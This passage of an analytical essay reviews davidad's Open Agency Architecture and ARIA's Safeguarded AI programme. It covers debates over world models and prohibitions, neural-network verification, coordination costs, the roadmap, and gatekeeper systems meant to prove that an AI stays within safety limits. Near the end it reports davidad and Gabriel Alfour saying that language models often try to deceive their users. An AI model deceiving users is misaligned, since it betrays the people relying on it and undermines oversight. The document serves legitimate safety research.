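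A longer argument about world models followed in 2024, when davidad, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and other researchers published a paper on what they call guaranteed safe AI, which combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, as OAA does. In the LessWrong thread about the paper, a sceptic said that hand-building a readable world model as smart as the AI was very likely "totally unworkable", even with vast amounts of AI labour. A defender replied that under davidad's plan AI systems can help build the model, and that it need not be as smart as the AI because it has to predict only the variables in the safety specification, for the range of outputs that the AI may produce.

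The sceptic doubted that this made the task easier, because almost anything can affect whether someone gets hurt. The defender replied that engineers can prove a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given size without modelling the climate, and cryptographers can prove a protocol secure, under stated assumptions, without predicting its users. In the same way, they said, a proof that an AI never copies itself to another computer might not need a very detailed model. The sceptic accepted that such checks improve safety, but said that conventional tools already cover many of them. The sceptic wanted to know whether a world model could verify important things that those tools could not. The defender suggested a detailed model of the human body, which could show whether a new drug was harmful even if the AI that designed the drug knew much that the model left out.

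The defender also used chess to explain why checking an AI against a learned model could be better than relying on people to test it. The rules of chess are much easier to learn than good play. Researchers could train one network to predict which moves are legal and what they do, estimate its error rate, and then prove that a chess program cannot lose within a certain number of moves under the predicted rules. Human testers could only say that they had not found a way to beat the program. If the real game departed from the predicted rules, the system could stop the program. The defender conceded that the program might exploit the remaining errors in those rules.

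The defender's answer is good for narrow tasks and corrects an exaggeration in the objection, but it is less convincing for OAA's original purpose. Each example works because people have found a small set of variables that is enough to decide the question, and nobody has yet found such a set for a pivotal process that would change the whole world.

### Prohibitions and good conduct

Some readers doubted the desiderata even assuming a perfect world model. One argued that prohibitions could not produce behaviour people would approve of, and proposed adding something like virtue ethics, which judges conduct by character instead of rules. In the plan, language models suggest rough strategies. The commenter wanted to instruct them to act as a "benevolent steward of the civilisation", so that training would favour the better policies among those that obeyed the rules. davidad liked the idea as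 an additional influence on training, but still wanted prohibitions good enough to avoid catastrophe.

The same disagreement continued in a separate thread, *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis*, where a critic claimed that no finite list of prohibitions would ensure humanity's survival. The critic accepted that mathematicians could define boundaries, but thought that respecting them was sometimes wrong and sometimes not enough. A surgeon crosses a patient's boundary for good reason, and killing Hitler in 1940 would have been ethical by most people's standards. In the critic's third example, an AI automates the whole economy, waits until people can no longer run it, and stops maintaining it, so that everyone dies without the AI having crossed anyone's boundary.

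A defender of the boundary approach answered that the patient consents to surgery. On the third example, the defender argued that an AI that promises to support people and then stops also violates a boundary, because it has stolen something from them. The defender said the case of Hitler might require a rule that minimises violations overall, but disliked how close this came to utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one with the best total consequences.

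The surgeon and Hitler examples are less of a problem for OAA than they seem, because davidad had already accepted that the plan would forgo some good actions, such as treating cancer. The abandoned economy is more serious because it ends in extinction. Calling it theft extends the idea of a boundary far beyond the skin and the senses. A simpler repair is to add one of the explainer's own desiderata, that the AI should not raise people's probability of dying. This would prohibit the scheme only if the proof covered a long enough period to include the collapse, which the plan's short time limits make less likely.

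Another reader complained that the explainer used "alignment" when it meant "safety". This reader took alignment to mean getting good things from AI and safety to mean avoiding bad ones, and thought davidad's plan was mostly about safety. The complaint is a fair criticism of the title but a weak objection to the plan, because davidad never claimed that avoiding catastrophe was the same as giving an AI good values.

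### Verified networks since 2022

The explainer's figure of a million verified neurons dates from 2022. Kolly and Segerie added that model checking for agents trained by reinforcement learning still worked only in simple environments, and they were unsure whether it could scale up within a few years.

The field has kept growing. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams entered the annual contest. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports eleven, and still calls neural network verification "an open problem". Each test consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A typical property is that no small change to a given image will alter how the network classifies it. The organisers allow at most six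 hours for a whole set of tests, or an average of 3.6 minutes per test in a set of a hundred. The benchmarks still include VGG16, the image-recognition network that davidad mentioned.

*Veriphi* (2026) describes the largest recent example, a network with 105.8 million parameters (adjustable numbers) that plans cargo logistics for Airbus. That is about a hundred times the explainer's figure, but the explainer's figure is for neurons, and a network usually has many more parameters than neurons. The verifier tried to prove that the network's plans would still satisfy the constraints if quantities such as delays and demand changed by up to 5 per cent. It succeeded on four of ten sample problems, in an average of 2.6 seconds per problem. Ten problems are very few, but the result shows that at least some properties of networks this large can now be proved.

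There are two main obstacles to going further. The first is that exact verification can take exponentially longer as networks grow. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, point out that the problem is NP-complete even for a common, simple type of network, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. The second is that faster methods give loose bounds. Their example starts with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each between −1 and 1. One layer computes *y*₁ = *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *y*₂ = *x*₁ − *x*₂, and the next computes

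*z* = *y*₁ + *y*₂ = 2*x*₁

The true range of *z* is from −2 to 2. A method that records only the range of each number gives *y*₁ and *y*₂ each a range of −2 to 2, ignores the relation between them, and so gives *z* a range of −4 to 4. If the safety limit were 3, the method would fail to certify a safe network.

The error can grow quickly with depth. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin split the work between two graphics processors and used this less demanding method for some of the intermediate steps, the bounds moved by up to about 6 for a four-layer network and by more than 700 for a six-layer one. Another way of splitting the work left the bounds unchanged and cut peak memory use by 34–39 per cent, but it does not remove the exponential search.

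Language models pose a further difficulty because their input is text. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 fragments. A verifier that can only query the model may have to try them all, unless the property concerns a set of texts with a simple formal description. OAA's checker could also inspect the policy's weights, so this limit does not apply directly, but it suggests that the conditions would have to be very well structured.

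A proof about a network may also not hold for the program that runs it, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while computers round numbers. Ladner and colleagues changed the competition's rules in 2026 because the old tolerance for rounding allowed two contradictory answers to both count as correct. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that tools that check the actual code solve only a single-digit percentage of cases involving whole networks.

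Most of these results concern a single pass through a network, whereas OAA needs a bound on what happens when a policy acts thousands of times in a changing world, with a credal set at every step. Progress since 2022 is therefore evidence that verifiers can handle bigger networks, but it is little evidence of whether they can handle the proofs davidad wants.

AI has advanced much faster at writing proofs. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that Anthropic and then OpenAI had released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a famous conjecture about the limits of efficient algebraic calculation, open since the late 1970s. Both proofs came with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. This strongly supports davidad's idea that people can let a powerful, untrusted AI search for a proof as long as a small,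 trusted program checks the result. It also makes it more plausible that AI could translate large amounts of science into formal language.

But mathematicians had already defined VP and VNP exactly, so nobody had to check whether the definitions matched the physical world. A proof in Lean would not reveal that the modellers had forgotten a toxic gas. Success with theorems also doesn't guarantee success with networks, since a trained network may behave safely without any reason simple enough to fit in a proof of manageable length. Ordinary software may benefit sooner. If AI can write programs together with proofs that they meet their specifications, verified computers should become cheaper, which would answer part of the zero-day objection.

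## Time, cost and cooperation

Faster proof-writing would make the plan cheaper, but other developers would still have to wait for it. Kolly and Segerie thought the major labs would have to stop building larger models for at least a year, or longer if the simulation needed a lot of computing power. They called this a high alignment tax. An alignment tax is the extra cost, delay or lost performance of building AI safely instead of by the cheapest method.

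The year would also come at a bad time for the labs. Writing the world model takes so much work that people would need help from AI systems close to general human ability. They therefore could not finish it years in advance. Once such systems exist, any lab that keeps developing AI may soon build something much more powerful. Kolly and Segerie concluded that the plan could fail quickly if general AI came sooner than expected or if the major labs could not all agree.

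Several readers expected agreement among the labs to be the hardest part. The reviewer who raised the robot factory doubted that the tax was politically feasible even if everything else worked. The commenter who described the plan as a system of boxes found the mathematics daunting, but thought governance and coordination were the key problem, as with every proposal to box an AI.

Another reader guessed that the simulation would take "closer to 60 years than 6"; the explainer's roadmap covered roughly six years. The reader gave no calculation, and a 2023 guess about how long people need to write formal models is weak evidence now that AI can do much of the writing. The commenter who would have settled for 80 per cent confidence agreed with the longer estimate. That commenter suggested testing in simulated worlds instead, following Jacob Cannell's proposal *LOVE in a simbox*.

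A further reply under Kolly and Segerie's post explained how the two proposals differ. Cannell's assumes that competition will decide how AI systems are built, so safety researchers can only adjust whatever design wins. OAA heavily constrains the design so that people can verify what the system knows and predicts. If those constraints make the AI weaker or slower, they add to the tax long after the year's pause ends.

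### Choosing the stakeholders

The plan also replaces the technical problem of finding the right goal for an AI with the political problem of negotiating the desiderata. Kolly and Segerie ask who the parties would be, and suggest countries, religions, companies and future generations. Someone would have to decide how to represent each party, how much weight to give it and how to measure what it gains or loses.

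The bargaining solver cannot answer these questions, because it needs the answers before it can start. Suppose it uses the Nash rule, a standard method that picks the policy with the largest product of the parties' gains. Policy A gives two parties gains of 9 and 2, and policy B gives each of them 5. With equal weights, B wins by 25 to 18. If the first party has three times the weight of the second, the rule cubes its gain, and A wins:

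9³ × 2 = 1,458, against 5³ × 5 = 625

Both policies are Pareto-optimal, so the choice between them depends entirely on the weights.

One commenter added that many stakeholders, such as families, nations and ecosystems, overlap or have no clear boundaries. Kolly thought the formal models should probably stay private, although this would make it harder to coordinate internationally and to involve many researchers. It would also make it harder for a government to trust a certificate, because its reliability would depend on a model that few people could inspect.

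davidad's reply, in the explainer's annex, is that a fair bargain makes a coalition easier to join. Decision-makers may prefer building a safer AI together to racing if they can see how the result would leave everyone better off. The argument depends on their believing that even the winner of a race would face a real chance of catastrophe, and davidad was more optimistic than some that many already believed it. Governments could also present regulation as a matter of fairness and public benefit as well as safety. davidad accepted that this requires saying who would have bargaining power, and mentioned citizens' assemblies and elected representatives.

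He also expected different labs to be good at different parts of the plan, so it would suit a shared programme like the International Space Station better than a single secret project like the Manhattan Project. Early versions of OAA might help the parties decide how to divide money and computing power for research.

This is a good argument that a coalition would be better for everyone than a race. It is less convincing about why each lab should join, because a lab that stays out could benefit from the safety the others provide while it keeps building. The parties would also have to agree on what counts as fair before fairness could be a reason to join.

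### OpenAI's alternative

Kolly and Segerie liked that davidad's plan describes an actual solution, with assumptions that people could test fairly soon, whereas OpenAI's 2023 plan left AI systems to find the solution. But they thought davidad's plan needed more capable AI than OpenAI's did.

Kolly and Segerie argued that an AI that can write papers good enough for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, can already speed up the development of its successors. An AI that can formalise most of science would come later. The labs would therefore be able to accelerate AI development before they could write the world model, and all of them would have to refrain from accelerating it. Kolly and Segerie conceded that OpenAI's plan "may still be more realistic", and that its automated researchers might even come up with davidad's plan.

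They were probably right about the order. In a 2026 dialogue with Vals, *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, davidad says that AI has been improving its own training data since 2024 and is now beginning to improve its algorithms.

Even so, automated researchers would probably make the most progress on failures that people can already define and measure. OpenAI's plan would also have to address failures that nobody knows how to measure, and a lower rate of measured failures does not prove that a model will avoid catastrophe.

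The reviewer who doubted the robot factory also understood that OAA would not let AI safely automate safety research, and concluded that the plan had to be a stable end state. davidad calls it a stopgap. If the reviewer is right, people would have to work out what should replace OAA largely without AI's help, and might depend on it for much longer than davidad intended.

### The roadmap

The annex gives dates for the fastest possible case. The first stage consisted of projects small enough for interns. In one, researchers would record how the hand-written rules in an existing model checker guide its search for a proof. They would train a language model to imitate those rules, replace the rules with the language model, and then reward it for solving problems, with larger rewards for faster solutions.

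davidad called the third stage, in which labs would commit themselves to the plan, "the critical thing". To reach it, the project would need credibility inside the labs, introductions to their chief executives, a clear request and a public position paper signed by famous researchers. The final date, 2029, was meant to keep the plan from feeling like a slowdown to people who want faster progress.

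In LessWrong's yearly review of 2023 posts, Segerie found the roadmap's non-technical work on track and its technical work behind, and thought the plan would probably not succeed in time. The table combines that review with what has happened since.

| Stage | Planned date | Aim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Third quarter of 2023 | Prototypes, a common mathematical framework and AI help for model checkers | Segerie found the framework in progress and most of the rest not done |
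| Industry projects | Fourth quarter of 2023 | First projects inside AI companies | Segerie thought ARIA's funding had made this stage unnecessary |
| Lab commitments | Late 2024 or 2025, and no later than 2028 | A formal agreement by labs to invest more in OAA | ARIA's money and a position paper, but neither is a commitment by labs |
| Consortium | By 2029 | An international body to build OAA | ARIA judged international agreement less likely in 2026 |

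Segerie called the third stage "almost here", citing ARIA's funding and the paper on guaranteed safe AI that davidad wrote with Yoshua Bengio and others. This is generous, because the paper was one of the things the project needed before it could ask the labs for a commitment, and ARIA's money comes from the British government rather than the labs. Segerie also wrote that international coordination was an even bigger bottleneck than expected for every plan of this kind, because few policymakers would consider an AI equivalent of CERN.

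### The missing prototype

Segerie's greatest concern was that nobody had published a prototype. The roadmap had included a toy "infra-Bayesian Super Mario", followed by a model of an electricity grid. Segerie argued that if the toy was easy to make, someone should have made it by then, and if it was hard, people needed to know that. The lack of prototypes was Segerie's main reason for not recommending "safe by design" AI to policymakers.

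A reader who had studied infra-Bayesianism under Vanessa Kosoy for half a year replied that the phrase made no sense. Kosoy could not guess its meaning either. The reader became very sceptical of the plan because the only part they knew something about seemed to be nonsense.

The explainer's definitions suggest a fairly simple meaning. Suppose the probability that an enemy in the game turns towards Mario is between 10 and 40 per cent. Running past the enemy is fatal if it turns, and jumping over it is fatal 15 per cent of the time whether or not it turns. A planner that uses a single estimate of 12 per cent would run. A planner that uses the whole range would jump, because the risk from running could be as high as 40 per cent. A checker could then certify that the jump stays within a 20 per cent limit on the risk of death.

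This uses credal sets and worst-case reasoning but little of Kosoy's wider theory, which may be why the name puzzled people who knew the theory. The confusion is therefore only weak evidence that the idea lacks substance. But it supports Segerie's complaint, since a working demonstration would have cleared up the confusion.

Another reader guessed that the phrase meant demonstrating ARIA's planned safety system in a video game, and later found an ARIA funding call for small prototypes in games such as Atari's. One commenter had wanted a more practical version from the start, one that could give probabilistic guarantees for AutoGPT, a program that lets a language model work through tasks by itself. The commenter thought a useful product would be more likely to be adopted.

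Segerie also suggested a fallback called constructability, which the plan had helped to inspire. A LessWrong post from April 2024 had argued that it may soon be feasible to build general AI out of plain code. Developers would use ordinary software engineering without formal verification. People could still read what they were approving, as in OAA, but they would no longer have a certificate. Tests and code review can find many mistakes, but they cannot cover every situation a powerful AI might meet.

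### ARIA's programme and its pivot

davidad stopped using "OAA" as a proper name in 2024, though davidad still considered its successor, Safeguarded AI, an open agency architecture. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's web page, gives its budget as £59 million. The programme began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027.

The first thesis of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme was more modest than the explainer's plan. According to Ammann's revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, the programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Success was supposed to persuade people to deploy powerful AI only through "gatekeepers", systems that verify what the AI does. ARIA set aside £18 million for a non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning this would need.

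In November 2025 ARIA cancelled that part of the programme. davidad explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. A special team now seemed much less valuable, because ordinary AI development would probably soon supply many of the skills the programme needed. He had already thought that probably no applicant would win the money. When ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they did not stop, davidad quickly agreed to do so.

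The £18 million went to the programme's mathematical tools. ARIA then dropped a planned funding call for AI in physical systems such as power grids and moved its main effort to cybersecurity. It had hoped to demonstrate a way of offering AI to users that was safer than a general-purpose chatbot. ARIA said rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous AI with both civilian and harmful uses might not become openly available.

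Faster progress supports Kolly and Segerie's hope that nearly general AI could help write the world model, but it leaves less time to form a coalition and to meet the deadline in the draft's Model-Checking Feasibility Hypothesis. Open access to dangerous AI also means that an agreement among a few labs cannot restrain everyone who has it. Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and that the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient instead. This is the strongest evidence so far against the roadmap's last stage.

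The pivot gives little evidence about the other assumptions. ARIA now funds teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, and under the current *Safeguarded AI* funding call, a separate team will try to break each system. davidad first proposed a verified firewall as a demonstration. Such a firewall could show that AI makes formal verification much cheaper, and would help answer the zero-day objection. But it does not need a model of chemistry or a definition of harm to a person, so its success would provide almost no evidence about Scientific or Deontic Sufficiency.

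Much of the original mathematics survives in the tools. Ammann wants a common framework for many kinds of model, including uncertainty that has no single probability, and structured version control so that many AI agents can work on a model at once. The tools should also express limits on how much harm an AI adds compared with doing nothing. One such condition would be

*P*(harm under the policy) − *P*(harm if the AI does nothing) ≤ ε

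This resembles the footnote in davidad's draft that counts only the difference made by the AI's own actions.

Ammann's thesis also describes a possible way to prove things about a policy that acts thousands of times. One type of certificate, called a supermartingale, uses a function *V* that gives every state a score of zero or more, and a score of at least 1 to every catastrophic state. If the checker can prove that the expected score never rises from one step to the next, then

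*P*(a catastrophe ever happens) ≤ *V*(*s*₀)

where *s*₀ is the starting state. A condition on single steps therefore covers any number of steps, and an untrusted AI can search for *V*. With a credal set, the condition would have to hold for every distribution in it. The checker would also have to verify it in every state that matters, which brings back the problem of loose bounds when the policy and *V* are large networks.

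The funding for Kosoy's research has ended. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists her project on learning-theoretic AI safety as closed. At least six other projects are also closed, so this does not show that ARIA has rejected the approach.

davidad handed the programme to Nora Ammann in the spring of 2026 after almost three years and became its technical adviser. According to ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026), directors normally serve for three years, and Ammann had helped to shape the programme from the start. The handover has no clear bearing on whether the original plan could work.

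### davidad's later views

davidad's change of mind about AI is more relevant. In the replies under the draft, davidad had said that he would prefer to trust AI systems as something like virtuous moral agents. He proposed OAA because he feared that nobody would learn how to build such systems before general AI arrived.

By 2026, davidad thought the normal course of AI development would probably lead to systems able to end the acute risk period in a broadly acceptable way. He told Vals this, but added that the systems of 2026 would not yet be flawless overseers of a pivotal process. In Alfour and davidad's *Dialogue*, he says that language models seem to have grasped what it means to be good somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and that alignment is "much much easier than I had thought".

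If davidad is right, the plan is less necessary than it seemed in 2023, because Kolly and Segerie started by assuming that training on human feedback would fail. His new view does not change how hard the world model would be to build. It also rests on rather personal evidence. davidad says that talking to language models restored his confidence, and acknowledges that his earlier self would have found this very suspicious. Gabriel Alfour, the other speaker in the dialogue, objected that the models regularly lie to him. davidad agreed that they often try to deceive their users, and said that they do not reliably behave well.

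Davidad still considers the remaining risk, which he puts at 5–8 per cent, unacceptable. The Tribune's *What the UK-based researcher is warning about AI in about 5 years*, citing The Guardian, reports his warning that AI is improving faster than governments and society can make it safe.
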